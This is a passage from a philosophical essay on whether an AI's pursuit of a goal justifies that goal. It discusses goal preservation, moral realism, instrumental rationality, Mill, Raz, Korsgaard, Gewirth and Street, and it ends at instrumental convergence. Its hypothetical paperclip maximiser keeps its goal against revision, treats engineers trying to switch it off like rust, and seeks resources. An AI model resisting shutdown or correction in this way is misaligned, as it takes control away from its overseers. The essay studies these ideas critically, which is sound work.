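A machine that counts only today's paperclips has no reason to prefer either option. One that counts paperclips on both days will keep its goal. A machine that scores each day by the goal it will then have will switch, and it would do better still to adopt some goal that it could satisfy without effort. (It adds up numbers from two different utility functions, which makes little sense as a comparison of value, but nothing prevents a program from doing the sum.) In symbols, the machine that keeps its goal maximises

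$$\sum_t U_0(s_t) \quad \text{and not} \quad \sum_t U_t(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world on day $t$, $U_0$ is the machine's present utility function and $U_t$ is the function it will have on day $t$. People who worry about paperclip maximisers nearly always have the first sum in mind.

Even a machine that uses the first sum will sometimes change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which aims to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the same aim. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a less violent case, in which an agent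 changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it.

The maximiser changes its goal without judging that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. If the kidnapper had wanted ecosystems destroyed, the maximiser would have agreed just as quickly.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't give up its interest in paperclips and recognise that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was defending. The answer also has an implausible implication for people.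 If a man gives up a lifelong ambition because he comes to think it worthless, the answer implies that it was never his final goal, however single-mindedly he pursued it.

### Why people change their goals

If it is sensible to preserve one's goals, it is puzzling that people so often abandon their deepest ones. Dung suggests that our final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But hunger strikers override the drive for food for something they value more, and it is hard to see why the drive should count as their final goal and the cause should not. Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that humans and machines are very different, and that reasoning may influence final goals in humans but not in machines.

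Häggström thinks our flexibility is partly a sign of confusion. People don't know what their final goals are, or even whether they have any, so they try out one aim after another until something feels right. The paperclip maximiser has no such uncertainty about its goal. The nearest human equivalent he can think of is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But many addicts, unlike the paperclip maximiser, wish they didn't want what they pursue. They have evaluated their goal and found it bad, even if they go on pursuing it.

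In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion, a commenter suggests that when people reason about ethics they weigh some of their desires against others, and that this can't create an entirely new desire. If someone tells us it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, we will ask why, and on this view the answer can motivate us only if it appeals to something we already care about. This is close to Hume's view. It would explain why people revise their goals and the paperclip maximiser doesn't, since people have many conflicting desires and the maximiser has only one. An agent's ability to question a goal would then depend less on its intelligence than on how many other things it cared about.

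### From moral truth to moral behaviour

Many moral realists would say that this leaves out the main reason for changing a goal, which is that one discovers it to be wrong. Häggström's argument that a superintelligence would be moral relies on the same thought, and it has three steps:

1. Moral realism is true.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truths.
3. Knowing them would motivate it strongly enough to act on them.

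Häggström calls this combination of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but admits that if it is true, most of his case for goal preservation fails. The paperclip maximiser would then learn that making paperclips isn't worth the harm it does, and would stop making them.

The best support for step 2 comes from mathematics. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet humans have proved theorems about infinite sets, which nobody has ever seen or needed for survival. General reasoning seems to have taken us well beyond what it evolved for. A machine capable of taking over the world would be extremely good at mathematics, and realists say it would be strange if it could discover any sort of truth except moral ones.

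Mistakes in mathematics often lead sooner or later to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a bridge falling down, but a paperclip maximiser could hold its values forever without contradicting itself or making a false prediction. If reasoning works mainly by removing inconsistencies, it will lead an agent towards some consistent set of values, and there may be a great many such sets. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays raises the same difficulty. He knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label and that the pain will hurt just as much, so greater intelligence has no factual mistake to correct. Realists can reply that reasoning does more than remove inconsistencies, and that someone who thinks hard enough about pain will see that the day of the week doesn't matter. If so, step 2 requires a kind of insight that may not come with skill at mathematics and planning.

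Step 3 is a strong form of moral internalism. Dung notes that many internalists accept only a weaker form, on which a moral judgment motivates agents who are, for example, practically rational or psychologically normal, and other motives can override it. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be stronger than its moral motivation. Dung also says that realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers accept the whole argument than one might guess from the popularity of each premise.

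Even on the strong view, internalism settles only what counts as a moral judgment, as Dung replied to Häggström. More generally, Dung holds that moral understanding is distinct from moral motivation. A superintelligence might be able to reconsider its own goal, as Müller and Cannon expect, but if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to change that goal to fit its moral conclusions. Müller and Cannon discuss this possibility and ask whether an agent can have moral insight without motivation. Given Dung's reply, they can call what the machine has something less than insight, as long as they agree that it could still write ethics papers and make paperclips.

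If the realist argument succeeds, a superintelligence's behaviour would be excellent evidence about what is right, though people might not like what they learned. Häggström considers the possibility that the correct morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to create as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way. Someone who watched the machine destroy cities, without already knowing which morality is correct, couldn't tell whether it was acting rightly or its designers had made a terrible mistake.

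Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal as a point that may move through the space of all possible goals as the machine reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the correct morality if the Tall Order is true. An intermediate possibility is that there are a few dozen resting places, and the starting point determines which one the goal reaches. We would then learn something from where it settled, because most goals would not have survived the machine's reflection, but the result would also depend on where the designers happened to start it.

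### Whether learning about the world includes learning ethics

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, offers a different reason, based on how agents learn, to expect intelligence and moral sensitivity to go together. Railton suggests that there is a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm. If so, removing a machine's moral sensitivity would also seriously damage its general intelligence. If designers had instead added ethics to a finished machine as a separate component, anyone could remove it and leave the machine as intelligent as before.

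Railton starts with infants, for whom other people are the most important part of the environment. To predict what people will do, a baby has to learn that they have goals, and later that their beliefs can differ from the baby's own. He compares this with how foraging animals build maps of their surroundings that aren't centred on themselves. A child who can represent how things are for someone else has much of what is needed to notice that an act would hurt that person. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

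Railton also appeals to research on psychopaths. The studies he cites found that they had serious deficits in attention and impulse control and were poor at foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves, unlike the brilliant, controlled psychopaths common in films. This is suggestive, but a single underlying problem could cause both the lack of moral concern and the poor planning, and a machine needn't have that problem. Railton himself mentions that people with Machiavellian personalities can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others.

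Railton answers the Machiavellian case by arguing that exploiting a community is easier than building one. Researchers measure how far people cooperate with trust games, in which players can gain by trusting each other but risk being cheated. Machiavellian people are more likely to play in the way economists call rational, but no known human community mostly plays like that, and the communities that work together best play least like that. Railton asks us to imagine some self-driving cars that pool what they learn about driving and others that each keep it for their own advantage. The cars that share will learn to drive safely much sooner. This is a good argument that a group of machines would benefit from cooperating, but a selfish machine could understand it and still cooperate only for as long as it benefited from doing so.

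Dung applies his distinction between understanding and motivation here too. Modelling other people's minds makes a machine better at knowing what hurts them, but it could use that knowledge to harm them or to help them. This doesn't fully answer Railton, who means by moral sensitivity a capacity to *respond* appropriately as well as to detect, and who thinks a machine could give other people's goals weight for their own sake. But he would need to show that learning to predict people tends to make a machine do this, and psychopaths and toddlers are weak evidence about machines. Dung also points out that Railton never says a superintelligence *must* be moral. Railton's claim is about what is likely to happen as systems learn, so it is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

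In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton observe that people still specify the goals of most AI systems, as a passenger gives a destination to a driverless car, and the systems choose only subgoals and plans. They don't think agency has to be limited in this way, since natural agents also form and modify their end goals. They suggest that natural agents do this because an agent with fixed responses copes badly when circumstances change. That explains why the ability to change goals is *useful* to an animal. A bird that starts caring about seeds when the insects run out has adapted to winter without considering whether seeds are worth caring about.

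### Building machines that respond to reasons

Engineers could try to build machines that evaluate their goals, whether or not intelligence alone would lead machines to do so. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks 2023) proposes this as an aim for AI research. The paper begins with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective, because people are bad at specifying what they want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Russell proposes that machines try to learn what people want while remaining uncertain about it, so that they have an incentive to ask for guidance and to let people switch them off.

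Wright and Sparks welcome this but think it doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want things that are bad or pointless. They want a machine to judge for itself which ends are good, by responding to the reasons for and against adopting them. They don't claim that machines could have the kind of freedom Kant thought morality required. In a later article, Sparks and Wright (2023) outline a model of rational agency inspired by Aristotle, as an alternative to the one AI researchers took from economics. Railton similarly argues that highly capable machines that can question their goals on grounds such as harm or bias are dangerous, but less dangerous than those that can't.

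Wright and Sparks also say that a machine which doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is. We can use the word this way, but then we can't argue from a machine's intelligence to the merit of its goals, because we would have to know whether its goals were good before calling it intelligent. It would be more useful to test the machine on goals whose merit we already know, as we might check a thermometer in ice and boiling water before trusting it elsewhere. If the machine rejected the bad goals and could explain what was wrong with them, we would have some reason to listen to it about goals we were unsure of.

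### The timing problem

Häggström and Dung both assume that an agent with a final goal has good instrumental reason to keep it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require the agent to keep its goal, because an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

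Suppose the paperclip maximiser deletes its goal on Monday night and makes nothing on Tuesday. If it was irrational, it isn't obvious when. On Monday, while it had the goal, it made as many paperclips as it could. By Tuesday it no longer wanted any, and an agent isn't irrational for failing to pursue a goal it doesn't have.

A common account of instrumental rationality makes this less surprising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, a "wide-scope" requirement forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. An agent can satisfy the requirement by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Broome's man, singing on the windowsill of his burning hotel, could satisfy it by climbing out or by ceasing to intend to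 live. A standard objection, also described in the entry, is that these options don't seem equally rational. It would be less rational for the man to persuade himself that he can live without leaving the room than to climb out or give up his intention to live.

Critics of the timing problem reply that the maximiser is irrational on Monday, when it decides to delete its goal. It still wants there to be paperclips on Tuesday, and it knows that keeping its goal is a necessary means to that end. If it blew up its factory on Monday night, we would likewise call it irrational on Monday.

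Southan and his co-authors answer that the two acts differ. If the maximiser blows up its factory, it will fail on Tuesday to achieve a goal it still has, whereas if it deletes its goal, it will never fail to achieve a goal it has at the time. This is true, but an agent can be instrumentally irrational without ever failing. Someone who wants to survive a jump and deliberately leaves her parachute on the plane is irrational even if she lands in a haystack and walks away. She is irrational because she made that choice while aiming to survive, and the maximiser made the same kind of choice on Monday.

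Whether a rational agent must preserve its goals also depends partly on what it is to have a goal. A man who intends to finish a crossword can lose interest halfway through without having made any mistake, because he wanted to finish it only as long as he was interested. A mother who wants her child to be safe wants this even for a future in which she has stopped caring, so she would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to the child. The paperclip maximiser that counts paperclips on both days resembles the mother. Given its utility function, deleting the goal scores 10 and keeping it scores 20, so by the rule of maximising expected utility it must keep the goal. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the broader claim that *every* instrumentally rational agent must preserve its goals, because some agents may, like the man, want something only as long as they are interested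 in it.

Southan and his co-authors do not predict that machines will drop their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Their argument concerns instrumental rationality, not the rationality of ends. So even if they are right, a purely instrumental agent that gave up the goal of making paperclips would not have found anything wrong with that goal.

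### When a change of goal would be evidence

Recall the hiker who comes across a machine adding limestone to a lake and thinks there is a one in five chance that its objective is justified. A prankster chose the objective at random, so his choice tells her nothing. Suppose she now learns that the machine has been free to change its objective for the past year and has kept it. Whether this should affect her opinion depends on how likely the machine was to keep a justified objective, compared with an unjustified one. With some invented figures:

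| Type of machine | Chance of keeping a justified objective | Chance of keeping an unjustified one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never considers its objective | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Considers it, but judges by that same objective | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drops objectives at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighs reasons for and against it, with some errors | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |

If Häggström is right and the machine judges every goal by the goal it already has, its year of reflection doesn't help the hiker, however brilliant it was. The reflection also doesn't help her if Southan, Ward and Semler are right and the machine could have dropped its objective without being irrational, unless it would have done so for good reasons. But if the machine is the kind that Müller and Cannon think general intelligence implies, and that Wright and Sparks want to build, its decision can raise her estimate to about 43%,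 as the ecologist's choice did.

It is not enough that an agent can revise its goals for what it takes to be reasons, because it can do this badly. Many intelligent people have thought long and hard about their values and ended up with worse ones. If the machine kept 90% of unjustified objectives and only 30% of justified ones, the hiker's estimate should fall to about 8%.

The hiker also has to find out which type of machine she is looking at, and watching it change its goal won't always help. Someone who saw the paperclip maximiser start protecting forests, and who didn't know about the kidnapper, might well think it had concluded that its old goal was wrong.

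## Whether having or pursuing a goal gives it any standing

The hiker's calculation was based on the assumption that a machine's pursuit of an objective does nothing to justify the objective. Some philosophers disagree, and think that wanting something, or acting to get it, counts in favour of it, though perhaps only slightly. If they are right, even an objective that a prankster drew at random would have some justification once the machine began to pursue it.

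### From "desired" to "desirable"

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill tried to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He admitted that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense, but he thought there could be evidence for one. He argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Similarly, the only evidence that something is desirable is "that people do actually desire it". He concluded that since each person desires his own happiness, each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together.

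G. E. Moore thought Mill's comparison of "desirable" with "visible" was a play on words. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means what people *ought* to desire, just as "detestable" means what they ought to detest. The fact that people desire something proves only that they can desire it, and they can desire terrible things. If Mill's argument depends on the similar endings of the two words, a machine that wanted paperclips would equally prove that paperclips are desirable.

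Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, finds a better argument in the passage. On this reading, Mill thinks desire gives us evidence about value as sight gives us evidence about colour, and he never treats "desired" and "desirable" as equivalent. When a tomato looks red, that is evidence that it is red, although looks can mislead. When someone wants a piece of cake, the cake appears good to her, and this is evidence that it is good, although other evidence may outweigh it. The evidence is the content of the experience (the cake's being good), not the psychological fact that she is having it. Mill therefore starts from a claim about value and doesn't make the move from "is" to "ought" that Hume complained about.

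Critics have also attacked the step from each person's happiness to everyone's. If each of us desires only our own happiness, it seems that nobody desires the general happiness. Sayre-McCord replies that Mill takes people to see their happiness as good, not merely as good because it is *theirs*. Someone who wants a cake for herself may want it because she thinks the cake is good, and it would be just as good if her brother got it. If happiness is like this, we all have to admit that a stranger's happiness is good, even if we gain nothing from it. Sayre-McCord doesn't fully endorse the argument, because it relies on Mill's doubtful claim that people desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and its parts. In *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, Millgram (2000) finds the argument tight but incoherent, and blames Mill's instrumentalism, roughly the view that practical reasoning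 is only ever about means.

Even on Sayre-McCord's reading, an observer of a machine has little basis for using Mill's argument. She doesn't share whatever experiences the machine may have, and knows only that it pursues paperclips. A colour-blind man can learn from a friend that a berry is red, but only if he has reason to think his friend's eyes work. The observer would likewise need some reason to think things tend to appear good to the machine when they are good.

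Mill did not think that everything people pursue is desirable. He distinguished desire from will, and observed that people can keep willing from habit what they no longer desire. He added that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". If a machine keeps making paperclips only because its programmers set it up that way, and nothing about paperclips pleases it, its persistence resembles a habit and is not the kind of evidence Mill had in mind for showing that something is desirable.

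### The guise of the good

Mill's comparison between desire and sight is related to a much older idea, found in Aristotle and Aquinas, that anyone who acts for an end sees it as good in some way. Philosophers call this the guise of the good. A man who drinks too much may know that he shouldn't, but on this view he must see something good in the next drink, such as comfort or company.

One version of the idea is that to desire something is to *believe* there is a reason for it. Another is that a desire is more like a perception, in which the thing appears good whatever we believe. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, compares how well the two versions explain how desires respond to evidence, and favours the second. We normally give up a belief when we learn that it is false, but a straight stick in water still looks bent after we have measured it. Many smokers'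 desires persist in the same way, since a smoker may be convinced that a cigarette has nothing to offer and still want one.

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees that is off. The man is simply disposed to do this. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he doesn't dislike silence. Quinn thought that this disposition didn't give the man even a weak reason to turn on radios. It also doesn't help us understand him, because we still want to know what he sees in a radio's being on. The example supports the guise of the good as an account of ordinary human action. It is also a good counterexample to the idea that pursuing a goal is enough to give it standing, because the man reliably pursues a goal that isn't worth pursuing.

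David Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), agreed that to desire something is to regard it as something to bring about, but denied that this means regarding it as good. People in despair sometimes smash things precisely because doing so is bad. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan resolves that evil will be his good. Elizabeth Anscombe had suggested that even Satan must see something good in this, such as the freedom of refusing to submit. Velleman replied that such a Satan would be rather feeble, because he would still love the good and only be mistaken about where to find it. Small children are another difficulty, because they want things long before they understand that something can be worth wanting. They are less of a problem for the perceptual version than for the belief version, since a baby can see red before it has the concept of red. Sayre-McCord points out that Mill has to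 say something similar about desire if he thinks we get the concept of value from it.

The guise of the good is harder to apply to a system that represents no reasons. A simple chess program scores each position, but a high score shows only that the position is good *for winning*, as a sharp knife is good for cutting. Even if the position can be said to look good to the program, nothing in the program represents winning as good. Someone who accepts the guise of the good could deny that the program really acts for an end, or could limit the view to agents that can think about reasons.

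Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks that a person who has an end normally believes it is worth having, but that many animals repeatedly try to achieve their ends without being able to consider whether to have different ones. He also warns against thinking of people as animals with an extra ability. Our ability to think about our need to eat affects even that need, since we can decide to fast. If we can't infer what human agency is like from the behaviour of simpler creatures, we should be equally careful about attributing human attitudes to a chess program just because it pursues a goal as we do.

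A more sophisticated machine might really regard its goal as good, just as the man with the drink thinks there is something good about it. But the machine's opinion, like the ecologist's choice of objective, would be evidence for the goal only if the machine was good at judging such things.

### Whether a murderer can create a reason to buy poison

Raz thinks that having a goal does not always give someone a reason to take the means to it. A person who intends to go to Oxford does seem to have a reason to buy a train ticket. But if the intention were enough to create that reason, a man could create a reason to buy poison just by deciding to kill someone. Raz thinks the man's goal gives him no reason at all to buy poison, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. Philosophers call this difficulty bootstrapping, because the man would be making his act more reasonable just by making a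 decision. If adopting a goal could do this, a programming mistake that gave a machine the goal of making paperclips would also give it a reason to melt down people's cars.

Yet something seems wrong with a man who intends to poison someone, knows that he will have to buy poison, and doesn't intend to buy any. Like the man in the burning hotel, he isn't taking the means to his own end, and this seems irrational whether or not the end is worth pursuing. It is difficult to explain why without implying that he has a reason to buy poison.

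John Broome's answer was that we had misplaced the "ought". Let $E$ stand for intending the end, $B$ for believing that one must intend the means to achieve it, $M$ for intending the means, and $O$ for "it ought to be the case that". The two possible requirements are

$$(E \land B) \rightarrow O(M) \qquad \text{and} \qquad O\big((E \land B) \rightarrow M\big).$$

The first is narrow in scope, because the "ought" applies only to the means. If the murderer has the intention and the belief, he ought to intend to buy poison. The second is wide in scope. The murderer can also satisfy it by giving up his plan, so it doesn't follow that he ought to intend to buy poison. Broome treated beliefs the same way. Every claim entails itself, so if believing a claim meant that we ought to believe whatever it entails, every belief would justify itself.

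Raz objected that Broome had not completely solved the problem. Suppose the murderer has a *reason* to avoid intending the end without intending the means. There are two ways for him to avoid this, and buying poison is one of them. Since people have reason to do whatever would satisfy a reason they have, he has a reason to buy poison after all. (He also has a reason to give up his plan, and once he does either of these things the reason for the other disappears.)

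Broome replied that this pattern of reasoning leads to absurd results. Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. You could do so by eating lunch or by killing yourself, but surely you have no reason to kill yourself. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz answered that perhaps you do have one, but that it is so much weaker than the reasons against that mentioning it would be misleading. If your only reason to stay alive were to water a flower that will die in a few days anyway, he thought, it would be less clear that avoiding hunger gives you no reason to kill yourself.

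This reply need not imply that the murderer also has a reason to buy poison, one too weak to mention. Hunger is unpleasant, so there is something good about avoiding it, which could give you a weak reason for any way of doing so. There may be nothing good about the murder, and then it would give him no reason to buy the poison. By the time of this exchange, Broome no longer held that people always ought to meet the requirement.

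Raz concluded that there is no reason to avoid incoherence as such. If you discover that two of your beliefs contradict each other, you learn that at least one is false, but Raz thought this unimportant because you already knew that some of your beliefs were false. The fault in a would-be murderer who never gets round to buying poison is that his mind isn't working properly. He may have the same fault as someone who dithers over which goals to adopt, but it is still better for everyone that he fails.

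If Raz is right, a person's reasons for taking a means come from the value of the end, whether or not the person has that end. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to buy food for the child. So a person can have a reason to take the means without having the end, and the example of the murderer shows that having the end isn't enough to give someone a reason.

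Raz thinks that having a goal can affect what a person has reason to do if the goal is worthwhile. A collector may have a reason to buy a rare stamp that nobody else has reason to buy. For someone trying to run a marathon every day in August, running one on the 20th is crucial, while for anyone else it would just be a chance to find out what a marathon feels like. In these cases the person has the reason only because she has adopted a goal worth pursuing. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality mentions the suggestion that if two cans of beans are equally good, intending to take the one on the left may be enough to give you more reason to take it than the other.

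So taking on the job of adding limestone to the lake may give someone a special reason to order another truckload today, but only if the lake needs it, however long they have been doing the job. The hiker would have to know that the project was worthwhile before giving any weight to the fact that somebody was pursuing it.

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, reports that many philosophers now see Raz's objections as part of a broader doubt about whether we have any reason to be coherent. Most still think that if rationality makes any basic demands of coherence, one of them is that our means fit our ends. Sylvan disagrees, partly because much of the reasoning that philosophers call instrumental isn't really about means. For example, someone who respects your privacy will knock before coming in. Knocking is itself a way of respecting your privacy, not a means of producing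 more respect for it. A machine that maximises a score would have to treat privacy as another thing to produce.

### Korsgaard on instrumental reason

Some followers of Hume think that practical reason is only about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a simple objection to this view. If the only truth about reasons is that reasons for ends carry over to means, and nobody has reasons for any ends, then nobody has reasons for means either.

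In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard argued that instrumental reason depends on a distinction between the end a person wills and what she most strongly desires. A woman might announce that she is going to learn Italian and then watch television every evening. If her end is whatever her strongest desire moves her to do, her end was to watch television, and she achieved it. On this account, nobody could ever fail to take the means to an end, since any apparent failure would show that the person had a different end, and a principle that nobody can break gives no guidance. We can say that the woman failed only if learning Italian was the end she *willed*, even though her desire to watch television was stronger.

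Korsgaard holds that to will an end is to commit oneself to it, or to give oneself a law. She argues that a person can't do this without thinking that the end is good in some sense and that there is a reason to pursue it. If so, someone who accepts that people ought to take the means to their ends must also accept that there are standards for choosing ends.

One objection is that people sometimes pursue things in which they see nothing good. A man who stalks his former girlfriend may be disgusted with himself and still do it carefully or carelessly, so the standards of instrumental rationality seem to apply to him even though he hasn't endorsed his end. Korsgaard also argues that someone who *always* gave way to timidity, idleness or depression would never really will anything, and so would not exist as an agent. Critics reply that this gives us a reason not to be incoherent all the time,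 but not a reason to avoid incoherence on any particular occasion, since someone who idles away one evening is still an agent.

James Dreier drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept its conclusion. Achilles gets him to agree that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise adds this to his list of premises and still refuses, and he can go on doing so forever. Dreier argued that giving an extra end to someone who never moves from ends to means would be equally useless. Such a person couldn't respond to any practical reason, so instrumental rationality has a special status, and Dreier inferred that all ultimate reasons are instrumental. But this doesn't follow, because we can need an ability to respond to reasons without those reasons being about that ability, just as we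 need the alphabet to read books on other subjects.

Defining an AI system's objective as whatever its behaviour is organised to bring about leaves little room for Korsgaard's distinction between what an agent wills and what it ends up doing. A machine may be extremely effective without willing anything in her sense. If it does will its end, it regards that end as good, but this does not justify the end, since every human fanatic also regards their end as good.

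### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to show that anyone who pursues any goal at all must accept a moral principle. Each step is supposed to follow from the agent's own point of view:

1. The agent acts to achieve some purpose.
2. She therefore regards that purpose as good, at least by whatever standard led her to pursue it.
3. She can't achieve purposes by acting unless she has freedom (control over her own behaviour) and well-being (life, health and the other general conditions of successful action).
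4. She must therefore regard her freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. She must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to interfere with them. (This is the disputed step.)
6. Her ground for claiming this right is simply that she is an agent with purposes.
7. She must therefore accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

If the argument works, a paperclip maximiser that counts as an agent contradicts itself when it kills people. This wouldn't show that there is anything good about paperclips, because the argument gives standing to agents, whatever their goals, and limits what each may do to the others. The maximiser would have a right to some freedom, but no right to use that freedom to kill people.

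The difficulty with step 5 is that needing something is not the same as having a right to it. Gewirth answered that an agent who denies that she has the right must accept that other people *may* take away her freedom and well-being, which contradicts her earlier claim that she must have them. But "may" has two meanings here. It could mean that she doesn't mind if they do, which would conflict with step 4, or only that they would not be violating any duty to her, which is compatible with fighting them as hard as she can. For example, a chess player has to protect her king, but she doesn't think her opponent is doing anything wrong by attacking it.

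The paperclip maximiser could treat the engineers who want to switch it off as it treats rust. It has to stop both, but it needn't accuse either of violating its rights. Gewirth still has defenders, notably Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a long book answering objections to the argument. They have to show that merely pursuing purposes forces an agent to think about what others owe it. Step 2 is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on a version of the guise of the good.

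### Agents and "shmagents"

Korsgaard and Gewirth both try to derive standards of conduct from what it is to be an agent, an approach called constitutivism. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objected to all such theories. Suppose a constitutivist proves that nobody counts as an agent without a certain aim. A sceptic can reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent" instead, which is just like an agent but lacks that aim. Enoch compares him with someone who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate anyone. We can tell this person that he isn't playing chess, but this gives him no reason to try for checkmate unless he already has a reason to play chess.

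Luca Ferrero and other constitutivists answer that agency differs from chess. We can stop playing chess and do something else, but doing something else is still an exercise of agency. The sceptic can't consider whether to be an agent without deliberating, which is one of the things agents do. So he can't demand a reason to be an agent without already exercising agency.

Enoch has replied that being unable to escape something doesn't give it authority over us. If someone forced you to play chess forever, it would not follow that you had a reason to win. Constitutivists can say that this objection assumes an outside standard, and that if nobody can ask a question from outside agency, nobody needs to answer it. The dispute is partly about whether a standard can have authority over us just because we can't think without relying on it.

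Some machines may be real shmagents, since engineers could build a system that plans, learns and pursues an objective but lacks the aim that constitutivists think is essential to agency. Constitutivists reply that anyone who asks why he should be an agent thereby shows that he already is one. That reply doesn't apply to a machine that never asks the question, and such a machine could go on making paperclips without being subject to the standards of agency.

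### Coherent eccentrics

Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays to argue against theories that base reasons on desires. If the man's reasons depend on what he would want if he thought clearly and knew the facts, he has no reason to avoid agony next Tuesday, because his indifference doesn't rest on a factual mistake. Parfit found this incredible because he thought the fact that it will be agony is reason enough to avoid it.

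Sharon Street defended Parfit's man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She holds that an agent's reasons are whatever follows from the agent's own values, given the facts, and that there are no further facts about what matters that the agent could get wrong. She calls people like him ideally coherent eccentrics, and she accepts that if he really is coherent, he has no reason to avoid the agony.

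Parfit's man is harder to imagine than he first seems. Suppose he is due to have dental treatment on Wednesday, with an anaesthetic. On Monday he pays a pound to have it on Tuesday without one. Parfit stipulated that when Tuesday comes the man minds his present pain as much as anyone would, so once the drilling starts he will desperately want it to stop. He knows this on Monday but doesn't care, because the pain will be on a Tuesday. His preferences may be consistent at each moment, but he makes plans that he knows he will soon try to undo. We could remove the conflict by supposing that he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it, but then we might doubt whether what he feels is agony. If we are sure that he is irrational, our certainty may come partly from the conflict between Monday and Tuesday, rather than from seeing that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it.

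Other eccentrics have no such conflict. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. On Street's view, this Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people. This is hard to accept, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because most cruel people in real life have other values that give them reasons to stop. Other people would also have excellent reasons to stop Caligula.

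For Parfit, this would still leave out the most important point, that the victims' suffering matters whatever anyone values. Street holds that what matters to us depends on the values we happen to start with, and she accepts that if we had all been coherent Caligulas, none of us would have had a reason to help the victims. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has a reason to reject her view, but people who already doubt that any values are independent of everyone's outlook may prefer her conclusion to the alternative.

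The paperclip maximiser is another coherent eccentric only if it values paperclips, and Street takes valuing something to involve more than being disposed to pursue it. An agent that values an end takes itself to have reasons, including a reason to adopt the necessary means. A chess program doesn't do this, and whether a more advanced machine would is an open question. If the paperclip maximiser did value paperclips, and its values were coherent, then making paperclips could be justified *for it*, but this would give nobody else a reason to want them. The engineers it locked out have values of their own, and on Street's view those values give them good reason to try to switch it off.

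## Whether what most agents seek, or what wins, is worth seeking

Even if one agent's pursuit of a goal does nothing to justify it, the goal might seem to have some justification if nearly every agent pursued it, or if the agents that pursued it always beat the ones that didn't. Making paperclips is an unusual goal, but it is hard to think of an agent that would have no use for energy, and agents that neglect their own survival tend not to last.

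### Why agents with different goals want the same things

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost any highly capable AI system would try to protect itself, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. For example, a machine that counts grains of sand and one that looks for a cure for malaria both need electricity.

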